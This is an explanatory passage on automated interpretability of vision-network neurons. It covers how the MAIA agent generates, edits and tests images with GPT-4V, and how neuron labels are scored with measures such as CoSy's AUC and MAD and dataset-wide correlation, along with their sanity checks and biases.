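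Defenders of the method can therefore say that nobody should use a single optimised image as the only evidence. Geirhos and colleagues agree that the images are useful for exploring a network, but advise researchers to combine them with other methods and not to use them to confirm a hypothesis. Showing people photographs alongside optimised images is not enough, though, since the mixture did no better in the patch experiment than either kind alone. The fur example worked because the team used the exemplars to check a specific prediction.

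An optimised image shows that its contents together produce a high activation. That can be enough to reject a label, as when flowers alone activate an output called "bee". The image also shows what the neuron can respond to at the extreme, where activations may be far higher than any photograph produces. It gives little information about weaker responses, which in ResNet-50 account for most of a neuron's effect.

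Optimising an image to excite a neuron does not reveal which of the image's features matter. DiffExplainer's picture for "dog sled" contains dogs, snow and trees, and the classifier might depend on all three, on any one of them, or only on the texture of the snow. Finding out requires controlled tests, such as showing the classifier the same dogs on grass.

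## How does an agent generate, edit and test images?

An agent is a language or vision-language model that chooses its next experiment and runs it with tools. Rott Shaham and colleagues presented MAIA (Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent) in 2024 at ICML, a machine learning conference. To their knowledge, it was the first agent with image tools for studying the inside of a neural network. MAIA can run controlled tests, which activation maximisation does not include.

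### An earlier agent for text

Researchers first used language models to explain neurons inside other language models, as Bills and colleagues did with GPT-4 in 2023. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, MAIA extends their method by adding tools for generating and editing images and by working iteratively, so that the results of one experiment shape the next.

Some of MAIA's developers had already built an agent that probes a system interactively, which they published in 2023 with a benchmark called FIND (Function Interpretation and Description). MIT CSAIL, the team's laboratory, describes FIND as a dataset of functions that resemble small calculations inside trained networks. The researchers know what each function does, so they can check the agent's description against it. The earlier agent explored its inputs only through language, so it could not show a neuron a picture.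 MAIA can show neurons images, and its developers can check its descriptions using synthetic neurons whose behavior they already know.

### The loop and the System class

A user starts MAIA with a question, such as what unit 122 in layer 4 of ResNet-152 responds to. The surrounding software sends the question to GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, together with a description of the functions it can use. GPT-4V replies with a short Python program. The software runs the program and sends back the results, which can include numbers, images and text. In outline:

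```
conversation = description of the functions + instructions for the task
repeat:
    reply = vision_language_model(conversation)
    if reply contains a final label:
        return the description and the label
    results = run the program in reply
    add reply and results to conversation
```

The functions are grouped into two classes, System and Tools. System gives the agent access to the neuron. The agent specifies a network, a layer and a unit number, and can then pass in any list of images. For each image, System returns the neuron's highest activation and a masked copy, which is darkened except where the activation is above the 95th percentile.

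The number measures how strongly the neuron responds, and the mask marks where in the image it responds. The mask doesn't show everything the response depends on. If a neuron responds to grass only when animals are nearby, the mask would cover the grass, and the agent would have to change the animal to discover the condition.

The system needs only the neuron's output value, not gradients, and it needs no training to work on a new network. The developers also used it on output categories and synthetic neurons. For an output category, the output value is the probability of that category. For a synthetic neuron, an object detector supplies both the output value and the mask.

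### The tools

The Tools class has six functions:

| Function | What the agent supplies | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| `dataset_exemplars` | The neuron | The 15 ImageNet photographs with the highest activations, masked |
| `text2image` | A list of prompts | One generated image per prompt |
| `edit_images` | A list of prompts and an equally long list of edits | Each generated image, followed by its edited version |
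| `describe_images` | Images and their titles | A description of the highlighted region in each image |
| `summarize_images` | Images | One description of what the highlighted regions have in common |
| `log_experiment` | Activations, images, titles and notes | An entry that later experiments can use |

MAIA often starts with the exemplars, although it doesn't have to. They come from ImageNet's validation set. Rott Shaham and colleagues provide precomputed exemplars with the released code, so users don't have to run the whole dataset through the network first.

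The original system used Stable Diffusion 1.5 for `text2image`. The agent can write prompts that show the same thing in different settings. For one neuron, MAIA generated images of a pet and a child, each wearing a bow tie. It can also combine things that photographs almost never show together. In another experiment, it added antelope horns to a horse.

InstructPix2Pix, an image-editing model, carries out the edits. In the documentation that GPT-4V receives, `edit_images` takes a prompt for the starting image instead of an existing picture, so the agent edits images it has generated, not the photographs among the exemplars. The function returns each original next to its edited version, so the agent can check whether the original activates the neuron. If a generated dog doesn't activate it, the agent learns little by replacing the dog with a cat. An example in the documentation pairs one prompt,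 a dog standing on the grass, with three edits that make the dog sit, run or eat. Since the generator may draw a different dog each time, the agent should compare each edited picture with its own original.

MAIA can look at images itself, but after proposing "bow ties" it may see bow ties in an ambiguous picture. `describe_images` and `summarize_images` therefore send the images to a new instance of GPT-4V that isn't given the hypotheses or earlier experiments. The developers observed that MAIA calls these tools when its previous hypotheses have failed or when the images are complicated. The new instance isn't influenced by the hypotheses, but if GPT-4V tends to mistake one texture for another, both instances will probably make that mistake.

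MAIA chooses what to record in its log, and results it doesn't log are unavailable in later experiments. The log can also include a threshold set by the exemplars. If the generated images fall short of it, the entry includes an instruction to continue experimenting. Without this threshold, the agent could compare several weak activations only with each other and accept the strongest of them.

### What the developers ask of the agent

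GPT-4V's task is to describe the concepts that "maximally activate" the neuron. After each result, it summarises what the activating images have in common, ignoring earlier hypotheses. It then lists several hypotheses, which can name different concepts, explain the same images in different ways, or describe one concept at different levels of generality. It writes a program that tests all of them and revises the list based on the results. Rott Shaham and colleagues tell it to continue until it has proved or disproved every hypothesis.

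The agent answers with a description and a short label. The description has to be specific, for example "dogs running on the grass" instead of "dog", and cover everything the neuron responds to. If the neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, the agent joins them with "OR". A label can name a part or include a condition, as in the developers' samples "wheels on cars" and "grass surrounding animals".

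These instructions favour strong activations. An agent can complete the task as stated and still be wrong about images that activate the neuron weakly, which account for much of a neuron's effect in ResNet-50. Under one rule, the agent can update its hypotheses only if the new activations are higher than in previous experiments. This may keep it from following up images that the neuron barely responds to, even though a low activation is often the most useful result of a controlled test because it can rule out an explanation.

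### One neuron, round by round

A partly fictional example shows how an agent combines generating, editing and testing images. The images of bow ties on a child and on a pet come from the MAIA paper, as does the edit that replaces a bow tie with a plain shirt. The other images, the hypotheses and all the activations are fictional.

| Round | Image | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 exemplars: people and a few dogs in formal clothes | 9.1 to 12.4 |
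| 2 | Child wearing a bow tie | 10.2 |
| 2 | Dog wearing a bow tie | 9.6 |
| 2 | Man in a suit with an open collar | 1.9 |
| 2 | Woman wearing a scarf | 1.4 |
| 2 | Close-up of a bare neck and chin | 0.8 |
| 3 | Red bow tie on a child, then a plain shirt instead | 10.0, then 1.1 |
| 3 | Red bow tie on a child, then a blue one | 9.7, then 9.5 |
| 3 | Red bow tie on a child, then on a cat | 9.9, then 9.2 |
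| 4 | Girl with a bow in her hair | 8.3 |
| 4 | Gift box with a ribbon bow | 7.8 |
| 4 | Ribbon lying flat on a table | 0.9 |

In round 1, the agent retrieves the exemplars and asks a separate instance of GPT-4V to summarise them. All the highlighted regions are around the neck. The agent lists four hypotheses: bow ties, formal suits, anything worn around the neck, and necks and chins.

In round 2, the agent writes five prompts to distinguish between the four hypotheses. A neuron for formal suits should respond to the man with the open collar, one for neckwear should respond to the scarf, and one for necks and chins should respond to the close-up. None of these three images activates the neuron much, but both images of bow ties do.

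The images in round 2 differ in many ways besides the bow tie, so the agent uses edits in round 3. Its program looks roughly like this:

```
def run_experiment(system, tools):
    prompts = ["a child wearing a red bow tie"] * 3
    edits = ["replace the bow tie with a plain shirt",
             "change the colour of the bow tie to blue",
             "replace the child with a cat"]
    images, titles = tools.edit_images(prompts, edits)
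    activations, masked = system.neuron(images)
    notes = tools.describe_images(masked, titles)
    tools.log_experiment(activations, masked, titles, notes)
```

The program produces three original images and three edited versions. Replacing the bow tie lowers the activation by 8.9, while changing its colour or its wearer lowers it by less than 1. The results show that the bow tie matters, but not which of its features matter. The agent adds a broader hypothesis, that the neuron responds to any bow.

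Round 4 supports the broader hypothesis. The hair bow and the gift ribbon both activate the neuron, though less than a bow tie does, and the flat ribbon shows that the material alone is not enough. The agent's final description is "bows tied in fabric, most strongly bow ties, whatever their colour and whoever wears them", and its label is "fabric bows".

The example also shows a problem with the rule about updating. The highest activation in round 4 is 8.3, below the 10.2 from round 2, so an agent that followed the rule strictly would have kept its hypothesis and given the label "bow ties", which is too narrow. GPT-4V may not apply every instruction that strictly.

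### Why edits replace things instead of removing them

The developers tell MAIA to write instructions such as "replace the bow tie with a plain shirt" or "change the colour of the bow tie to blue" instead of ones such as "remove the bow tie", because the image models often fail at negative instructions. InstructPix2Pix sometimes leaves the object in place, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 has trouble drawing a flagpole without a flag.

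One likely reason is that image generators learn from captions, which mostly mention what a picture contains. The prompt "flagpole without a flag" still includes the word "flag", which makes a flag more likely to appear. An instruction to remove something also doesn't specify what should fill the gap, as an instruction to replace it would.

A failed removal is particularly harmful in an experiment. If the bow tie is still there after the edit and the activation stays at 10, an agent that assumes the edit worked would wrongly conclude that the neuron doesn't need the bow tie. The agent can catch the error by looking at the edited picture or having a separate instance describe it.

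Replacements have a drawback too, because they change two things at once. When a plain shirt replaces a bow tie, the activation may fall because the bow tie is gone or because the shirt suppresses the neuron. The second explanation is realistic, since Hesse and colleagues found many neurons with suppressing features. The agent can distinguish these explanations by trying several replacements. If a shirt, a necklace and a bare neck all lower the activation to about 1, the loss of the bow tie is the simplest explanation. If only the shirt does, the shirt is probably responsible.

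### What can run in parallel

Much of an agent's work can run in parallel, but the rounds for a single neuron must run one after another. `text2image` takes a list of prompts, and the images don't depend on each other, so a computer with enough memory can generate them all at once. The same is true of the edits and the activations. An agent can therefore test several hypotheses in one round, as in round 2 of the example.

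The released code accepts a list of layers and units, or a file containing one, and saves the results as a web page. The experiments on one neuron never use the results for another, so a user can split the list among several machines.

Successive rounds have to wait for each other because each program depends on the previous results. In the example, nobody would have thought of testing a gift ribbon before the bow tie had become the leading explanation. The time for one neuron is therefore at least

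number of rounds × (time to write a program + time to run it).

Suppose that GPT-4V takes 30 seconds to write a program, that each program generates ten images, and that each image takes five seconds. A round then takes 80 seconds if the program generates the images one at a time, or 35 seconds if it generates them all at once. With seven rounds, the median for the human experts, a neuron takes about nine minutes at the slower rate and four at the faster one. At the faster rate, the 2,048 channels in the last stage of ResNet-152 would take 139 hours with one copy of the agent, or about 4.4 hours with 32 copies. More copies would shorten the total further, but each neuron would still take about four minutes. Limits on how often users can call a commercial model may also prevent so many copies from running at once. Rott Shaham and colleagues mention such limits as a drawback of commercial image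 tools and of GPT-4V.

Working in rounds lets an agent use its images to test the explanations it hasn't yet ruled out. With three features that can each be present or absent, it could instead test all eight combinations in one round. But ten features give 1,024 combinations, and the agent would still have to identify the features in advance.

The best balance also depends on how much input the model can take in. In *AnyBottle*, the agent runs on local vision-language models that can take in about 32,000 tokens, the pieces into which a model divides its input. The agent's instructions recommend only one to three prompts or edits per program. If the agent follows them, it can try at most 75 prompts or edits per concept within its limit of 25 rounds, and little of this work can run in parallel.

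### How much do generated images add?

The developers measured the value of the tools with an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces parts of a system. They tried labelling from exemplars alone, labelling from generated images alone, and replacing Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DALL-E 3, a newer generator from OpenAI. They used the neurons that human experts had also labelled, about 25 from each of three networks: ResNet-152, the image half of CLIP, and DINO, a vision transformer trained without category names.

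To score a label, they generated images that fit it and neutral images that have nothing to do with it, and recorded the neuron's average activation for both. A good label should produce a high average for the matching images and a low one for the neutral images. The table gives the first average minus the second:

| Network | Exemplars only | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.53 − 1.54 = 1.99 | 3.56 − 1.33 = 2.23 | 4.64 − 1.53 = 3.11 |
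| DINO | 1.48 − (−0.37) = 1.85 | 1.98 − (−0.23) = 2.21 | 1.88 − (−0.27) = 2.15 |
| CLIP | 2.34 − 1.90 = 0.44 | 3.62 − 1.75 = 1.87 | 4.34 − 1.90 = 2.44 |

The middle column probably shows the full system with its usual generator. Rott Shaham and colleagues label the three columns only "ImageNet", "SD-v1.5" and "DALL-E 3", so the middle one could also mean generated images alone. But in the main experiment, with 100 neurons per network, the full system's neutral averages were 1.33 for ResNet-152 and 1.75 for CLIP, exactly as in this column. Its averages for matching images were also close, at 3.50 and 3.41. If the column showed generated images alone, removing the exemplars would have slightly improved the results, yet the team reports that both restricted versions did worse than the full system.

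On this reading, the table shows what the agent gains when it can generate images as well as look at exemplars, but it has no figures for generated images alone. Adding generated images raises the difference by 0.24 for ResNet-152, 0.36 for DINO and 1.43 for CLIP. For CLIP, labels based on exemplars alone barely distinguish matching images from neutral ones.

The team concludes that MAIA is limited more by its tools than by its ability to use them, since a better generator improved the results. The figures support this for ResNet-152 and CLIP, but on DINO, DALL-E 3 did slightly worse than Stable Diffusion 1.5. In the conference version of the evaluation, the team also uses DALL-E 3 to generate the images for scoring labels. An agent that has experimented with DALL-E 3 may therefore have an advantage, because its label fits the way DALL-E 3 draws things.

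With so few neurons tested per network, small differences may be due to chance. A plain average also gives the most weight to neurons with large activations. In the main experiment, images matching MAIA's labels produced an average activation of 7.28 in the first layer of ResNet-152 but 0.78 in the next stage.

### Finding neurons that depend on the background

A second experiment gives clearer evidence that testing images helps. The developers trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-152, to recognise four dog breeds. In the training images, each breed usually appeared against one kind of background, such as snow or jungle. The test images paired breeds and backgrounds differently, so a network that relied on the background would make mistakes.

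The developers selected 50 informative neurons from the last layer, and MAIA had to decide which of them responded to a single breed regardless of the setting. They told it the four breeds and the kinds of background, but not which breeds were paired with which backgrounds. MAIA often generated images of all four breeds in different settings. If the exemplars all had the same background, it checked whether the neuron depended on that background. If it was unsure, its instructions favoured rejecting the neuron.

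MAIA kept 22 of the 50. The team then trained a simple classifier on the activations of these neurons alone, still using images with the misleading backgrounds, and compared it with classifiers based on other selections:

| Neurons used | Number | Accuracy on the test images |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the last layer | 512 | 73.1% |
| The 50 informative neurons | 50 | 77.9% |
| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | 70.5% |
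| Choice based on MILAN's labels | 23 | 78.6% |
| Choice by GPT-4V from exemplars | 23 | 69.0% |
| Choice by MAIA | 22 | 83.7% |
| Statistical choice using images with balanced backgrounds | 22 | 86.5% |

The fifth and sixth rows are the most informative comparison because both selections used GPT-4V. It did no better than a random choice when it had only exemplars, but came within three percentage points of a method that had access to balanced images when it could run experiments.

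The experiment suited MAIA in one respect. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had produced all the dog images the network was trained on, and MAIA used version 1.5, so its test images probably looked similar. A network trained on photographs might respond less predictably to generated dogs.

Rott Shaham and colleagues also used MAIA to look for biases in the output categories of ResNet-152, keeping the same tools and changing only the written task. Given the name of a category, the agent had to find settings in which the network gave it a low probability even though the object was there, or favoured one kind of example. It found no such bias for "flagpole". The team calls this experiment preliminary, and it revealed only broad types of failure.

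### Changes since 2024

The vision-language model is the easiest part to replace. In 2024, the developers tried freely available models instead of GPT-4V. These performed much worse, though early experiments suggested that further training could help.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAIA, a successor to MAIA that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. SAIA has much the same tools as MAIA, but it studies which features a whole model relies on to recognise something, such as whether a vase detector depends on flowers. Its biggest addition is that it tests its conclusion on new images generated by FLUX.1-dev and returns to experimenting if the conclusion fails.

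Open models have since become usable for this work. OpenMAIA, from 2025, is a version of the agent built on them, and *AnyBottle* (2026) also uses local models. The changes to the instructions for *AnyBottle* show how its developers adapted the agent:

- The agent receives the exemplars at the start instead of having to request them.
- It writes ordinary blocks of Python, while MAIA had to write a single function that ended by logging its results. It may not import or redefine the two objects that give access to the neuron and the tools.
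- A general display function takes the place of the log. SAIA has a similar function, which records images and text in a notebook that stays available throughout the experiment.
- The editing function accepts existing images as well as prompts, so the agent can start from a picture that already activates the neuron.

Editing an exemplar is an improvement because the original photograph is certain to activate the neuron strongly, whereas MAIA first had to generate a picture that did. Starting from a photograph also keeps the test closer to the images the network normally processes.

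However, the shorter instructions list no function for having a separate model instance describe the images. This is a disadvantage because the agent then has to interpret every image itself, with its hypotheses already in the conversation. SAIA still has a function for summarising images in words.

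## How is a label scored when the right answer is unknown?

For most neurons, nobody knows the right label, so researchers score a label by how well it predicts activations. They generate new images from the label and check whether these activate the neuron more than control images unrelated to the label.

Simpler checks work only in special cases. A label for an output neuron can be compared with the neuron's category name, and a label for a synthetic neuron with its known concept, but an ordinary hidden neuron has neither. Hernandez and colleagues compared MILAN's labels with descriptions that people had written from the same exemplars. Oikarinen and colleagues object that this comparison assumes a single correct description exists, which is doubtful for polysemantic neurons and for graphical patterns without a name. Kopf and colleagues point out that agreement with people who have seen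 only the exemplars mostly shows that a label fits the exemplars.

### MAIA's predictive evaluation

MAIA's developers compared labels from three sources: MAIA, MILAN and human experts. For each neuron, the procedure runs as follows:

1. A new instance of GPT-4 receives the three labels.
2. For each label, it writes seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for neutral images. For "intricate masks", the first group includes a Venetian mask and a tribal mask, and the second a red bus and a field of flowers. Three labels give 3 × (7 + 7) = 42 prompts.
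3. Another instance of GPT-4 takes each label in turn and picks, from all 42 prompts, the seven that fit it best and the seven that fit it least.
4. A text-to-image model draws the chosen prompts.
5. A program records the activations and averages them separately for the seven matching and the seven neutral images.

Because the prompts go into a common pool, one method's label can be scored on images that another method suggested. Suppose a neuron responds to wheels, and the three labels are "wheels", "cars" and "round objects". For "cars", GPT-4 would pick prompts for cars. Nearly all cars have wheels, so the label would score almost as well as "wheels". For "round objects", GPT-4 might pick prompts for clocks and balls as well as wheels, which would lower the average. If no method had suggested wheels, the pool might contain hardly any images of them, and all three labels would score about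 equally badly.

The developers therefore say that the evaluation "primarily discriminates between labeling procedures". It is informative only if at least one of the methods leads to relevant prompts, and a label that scores higher than the other two may still be wrong.

The averages are also on a different scale for each neuron. An activation of 3.5 can be unusually high for one neuron and ordinary for another, and seven neutral images are too few to tell which.

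### CoSy's two measures

CoSy, short for Concept Synthesis, scores one label at a time by comparing a neuron's activations on generated images of the label with its activations on a large set of control photographs. In the standard version for object classifiers, SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5, generates 50 images from the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of", followed by the label. The control photographs are usually the validation images of the dataset the network was trained on. For each image, CoSy averages the neuron's activation over positions before making the comparison.

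Let b₁ to bₘ be the activations for the m generated images and a₁ to aₙ those for the n control images. The first measure is the AUC ("area under the curve", after a graph that gives the same number):

AUC = (number of pairs with aᵢ < bⱼ) / (n · m).

A label's score is the probability that a random image generated from the label activates the neuron more than a random control image. The score is 1 if every generated image activates the neuron more than every control image, and about 0.5 if the label is unrelated to the neuron.

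The second is the mean activation difference, or MAD:

MAD = (average of b − average of a) / (standard deviation of a).

The standard deviation measures how widely the control activations spread around their average. Dividing by it makes scores comparable across neurons, which the averages in MAIA's evaluation are not.

Suppose that the control activations are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the activations for the label are 2.5, 4 and 5. There are 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. The 2.5 is higher than three of the control values, and the 4 and the 5 are each higher than all four, so

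AUC = (3 + 4 + 4) / 12 = 11/12 ≈ 0.92.

The averages are 3.83 for the label and 1.5 for the control images. The squared distances of the control values from their average add up to 5, so their standard deviation is √(5/4) ≈ 1.12, and

MAD = (3.83 − 1.5) / 1.12 ≈ 2.1.

This is the population standard deviation, which divides by n. Kopf and colleagues divide by n − 1, which gives a MAD of 1.8. With thousands of control images, the two versions give practically identical results.

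A single odd picture can inflate the MAD. If the 5 were a 50, the MAD would rise from 2.1 to 15.5, while the AUC would still be 11/12. However, the AUC can't rise any further once every generated image activates the neuron more than every control image does. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that it often reaches this maximum, so their method LINE uses the average activation to choose between candidate labels.

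CoSy needs no human judges, but it takes computing time. On three graphics cards, Kopf and colleagues needed about 12 minutes to generate 50 images for each of three labels. At that rate, scoring one label for each of the 2,048 channels in the last stage of ResNet-50 would take about 137 hours.

### How reliable are CoSy's scores?

Kopf and colleagues first checked whether the generated images resemble real ones. They made images of 50 ImageNet categories with two generators and five prompts, and used CLIP to measure how similar they were to photographs of the same category. SDXL with the close-up prompt came closest, with an average similarity of 0.72, and asking for "a painting of" the object reduced it to 0.64. For scene categories, the plainer prompt "photo of" worked better than a close-up.

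The team then compared how four classifiers responded to generated images and to photographs of the same category. The output neuron for the category was slightly more active for the generated images, but the two ranges of activation overlapped heavily.

The main test used 50 output neurons in each of the four classifiers. The average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 when the label was the correct category name, and between 0.44 and 0.49 when it was a randomly chosen category. The average MAD was between 6.5 and 13.1 for correct names and within 0.2 of zero for random ones. For six categories, the team generated the images from ten different random starting points. The AUC hardly changed, and the largest standard deviation was 0.004, for "beer bottle".

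These tests show that CoSy can distinguish a correct label from a random one. This is easy because a random category usually has nothing in common with the right one. A labelling method is more likely to produce a label that is almost right, such as "dog" for a neuron that responds to pets, and the tests didn't include labels like that.

A label can also score low because the generator depicts it poorly. Many of MILAN's labels are phrases such as "white areas", "similar patterns" or "nothing", and its average AUC was at most 0.65 on each of the six networks in the comparison. Kopf and colleagues think the difficulty of generating images from such phrases contributed significantly to these scores. They add that this difficulty also counts against the labels, since an explanation should be easy for people to understand. That criticism is fair for "nothing", but less so for "white areas", which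 could accurately describe what a neuron in an early layer responds to.

### Why a label that is too narrow scores well

Images generated from a label can show that the label is too broad, but they rarely show that it is too narrow. If a neuron that responds to all pets is labeled "dog", a generator given that label draws 50 dogs, and all of them activate the neuron. The test includes no images of cats, which would reveal the mistake.

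The control photographs do include some cats, but usually too few to matter. In the six-image example of Oikarinen and colleagues, two dogs and a cat activate a pet neuron, while a bear, a monkey and a flamingo do not. Add six photographs without animals, which don't activate it either, and assume that the activation is always 1 or 0. We can then score four labels by five measures, treating the photographs that fit a label as its concept images and the rest as control images:

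| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

Recall is the share of the images activating the neuron that fit the label, and precision is the share of the images fitting the label that activate the neuron. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one. Network Dissection applies the same measure to pixels. Correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. For the AUC, a tie counts as half a win, as is usual, although CoSy's formula counts it as zero.

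"Cat" misses two thirds of the images that activate the neuron, yet its AUC is 0.91. In a real dataset the score would be even closer to 1, because most concepts are much rarer than pets are among these twelve images. Suppose that a neuron is active on a share γ of all images and that a label covers exactly half of them. The other half ends up among the control images, where it makes up (γ/2) / (1 − γ/2) of the total. Each of these images ties with the labelled ones and costs half a win, so the AUC is

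1 − γ / (2 · (2 − γ)).

For γ = 1%, this is 0.9975. For γ = 0.1%, the share of a single category in ImageNet, it is 0.99975. A label that misses half of what the neuron responds to is then practically indistinguishable from a perfect one.

A label that is too narrow can even score higher than the correct one. If a neuron's activation is 9 for dogs and 7 for cats, images generated for "pet" will average about 8 and those for "dog" about 9, so "dog" gets the higher MAD. Similarly, if a polysemantic neuron responds to both dog faces and cupcakes, "dog faces" alone can score close to 1. Leaving out a condition is easier to detect, because it makes the label too broad. If a neuron responds to grass only near animals, most images generated for "grass" will fail to activate it.

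### Sanity checks for the measures

Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two mistakes into tests that any measure should pass. They started with images for which they knew whether each one showed a neuron's concept, and then damaged this information in two ways:

- In the missing labels test, they randomly chose half of the images that showed the concept and marked them as not showing it. This imitates a label that is too narrow.
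- In the extra labels test, they marked random other images as showing the concept until the number had doubled. This imitates a label that is too broad.

A useful measure should give a lower score after either change. The team scaled every measure to run from 0 to 1 and counted how many neurons lost at least 0.001. To pass, a measure had to show such a drop for more than 90% of neurons, both on average over eight sets of real vision and language neurons and for simulated neurons that matched a concept exactly. They tested 18 measures. The table gives the share of real neurons whose score fell, for nine of them:

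| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| AUC as in CoSy | 52.8% | 100% | No |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |

The F1 score combines precision and recall, and AUPRC summarises precision at every level of recall. Cosine similarity is correlation computed without first subtracting the averages. The team calls CoSy's measure "inverse AUC" because it uses "AUC" for a different measure, of how well the label predicts whether the neuron is active. AUC also fails, but on the extra labels test.

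Both of CoSy's measures fail the missing labels test, as expected from the calculation above. Recall fails the other test. This matters because many human evaluations measure little besides recall, since raters see only the images that activate a neuron most and judge whether the label fits them.

Real mistakes aren't random, so the team repeated the tests on ImageNet with real subcategories and broader categories. A label that is too narrow leaves out all cats, for example, rather than a random half of all pets. The same measures failed in the same direction. CoSy's AUC fell for 54% of neurons with real subcategories and for 52% with random halves.

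A measure can pass both tests and still be flawed. Cosine similarity passes, but it depends on a neuron's average activation, which has no bearing on what the neuron responds to. When the team added 1 to all the activations of one set of neurons, cosine similarity became almost useless for picking out the correct labels, while the other measures were unaffected.

Oikarinen and colleagues still see a use for generated images in scoring. When the only images marked as showing a concept are the ones generated for it, control photographs that happen to show the same concept count as negative examples. Measures that barely react to missing labels are a sensible choice here, because the unmarked photographs hardly affect the score. The team advises combining such a measure with one that can detect narrow labels. For example, one can calculate precision from generated images and recall from human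 ratings of existing photographs, then combine the two into an F1 score. Another option is to have a model judge whether each image, generated or not, shows the concept.

### Correlation over a whole dataset

Correlation is the main alternative to scoring with generated images. Oikarinen and Weng introduced a version for vision models in 2024, which Zaigrajew and colleagues use as a second measure alongside CoSy. It has three steps:

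1. Record the neuron's activation aᵢ for every photograph in a dataset.
2. For each photograph, have a model estimate how well it fits the label. Both teams use SigLIP, which scores how well an image and a text match, as CLIP does. Call this estimate cᵢ.
3. Compute the correlation between the two lists:

r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (n · σₐ · σ_c).

Here ā and c̄ are the averages, σₐ and σ_c are the standard deviations, and n is the number of photographs. If the activation is always high where the label fits and low where it doesn't, r is close to 1. For a neuron that responds to pets, a photograph of a cat lowers the score of "dog" because the activation is high and the estimate is low. A photograph of a bear lowers the score of "animal" because the activation is low and the estimate is high.

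The result depends on using the whole dataset or a fair sample of it. To save time, some researchers take half their images from those with the highest activations and half at random. With 25 images of each kind, correlation failed the extra labels test, and the score fell for only 60% of neurons. Images that fit a broad label without activating the neuron are too rare in such a sample.

How well correlation scores labels depends on the accuracy of the model that judges the images. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this on output neurons of a vision transformer, whose correct labels they knew. They scored every combination of neuron and label and measured how well the scores ranked the correct combinations above the wrong ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Correlation reached 0.9998 with ImageNet's own labels and 0.97 with SigLIP's estimates. The team then added 400 neurons for broader categories,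 so that many of the wrong labels were merely too narrow or too broad. Correlation fell to 0.94 with the true labels and to 0.70 with SigLIP's estimates. The judging model's errors therefore matter most when correlation has to tell a correct label from one that is too narrow or too broad, which is the distinction that makes correlation attractive. CoSy's AUC, computed on the same photographs, did worse in both cases, with 0.81 and 0.54.

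Like other methods that rely on existing photographs, correlation also can't separate things that nearly always occur together, such as dogs and grass.

A rare concept causes a further difficulty, because only a few photographs show it. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how far a score from a limited set of images can be from its true value. For the AUC, the error is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

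√( ln(2/δ) / (2 · ρ · (1 − ρ) · n) ),

where n is the number of images and ρ is the share that shows the concept. With 50,000 images and δ = 5%, the limit is 0.03 for a concept in 5% of images and 0.19 for a concept in 0.1% of them.

Searching through many labels widens the margin, because the best-scoring label may have won by chance. To cover all 20,000 candidate words at once, δ has to be divided by 20,000, which raises the limit for the rarer concept to 0.37. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore advise against scoring a label on the same images used to produce it.

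The formula gives a worst-case error for any neuron. By the same calculation, a CoSy score based on 50 generated images and 50,000 control images could be off by up to 0.19. The scores in the test with ten random starting points varied far less, but that test used output neurons with correct labels, whose scores were near 1 and had little room to vary.

### When the same generator finds and scores the labels

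Scoring with generated images becomes circular if the labelling method has already used the same generator. LINE has a language model propose labels, draws each with SDXL, and keeps the one whose images activate the neuron most. CoSy then draws that label with SDXL again to score it. A label could therefore score well because SDXL typically draws it with, for example, a background that a photograph of the same thing would not have.

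Zaigrajew and colleagues tested this by running LINE with FLUX.1-dev and leaving SDXL in place for the scoring. The table gives averages over six networks with 100 neurons each. The last column shows the best result that any of three older methods achieved on each measure:

| Measure | LINE with SDXL | LINE with FLUX | Best older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| MAD | 3.71 | 3.41 | 2.74 |
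| Correlation | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.041 |

Both CoSy scores fell, but LINE stayed ahead of the older methods. The correlation, which involves no generated images, barely changed. If FLUX had led to worse labels, the correlation should have fallen too, so the drop in the CoSy scores probably comes from the change of generator. If so, the shared generator accounts for about a fifth of LINE's lead in AUC and almost a third of its lead in MAD.

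The results behind these averages varied between networks. On a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, LINE with FLUX had a slightly lower MAD than the best older method. The correlation was higher with FLUX on one network and lower on another. SDXL and FLUX may also share biases that swapping one for the other can't reveal, such as a tendency to draw objects in their most typical settings.

All the correlations are very low, given a maximum of 1. This may be partly because SigLIP makes errors and partly because a few words can't capture everything that affects a neuron's activation.

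A labelling method can also gain an advantage by optimising the measure that later scores it. INVERT searches a dataset's category names for the one with the highest AUC. In the comparison by Kopf and colleagues, it had the highest or joint highest AUC on five of six networks, but CLIP-Dissect had a higher MAD on all four convolutional networks. LINE maximises the average activation on generated images, which is close to what MAD measures.

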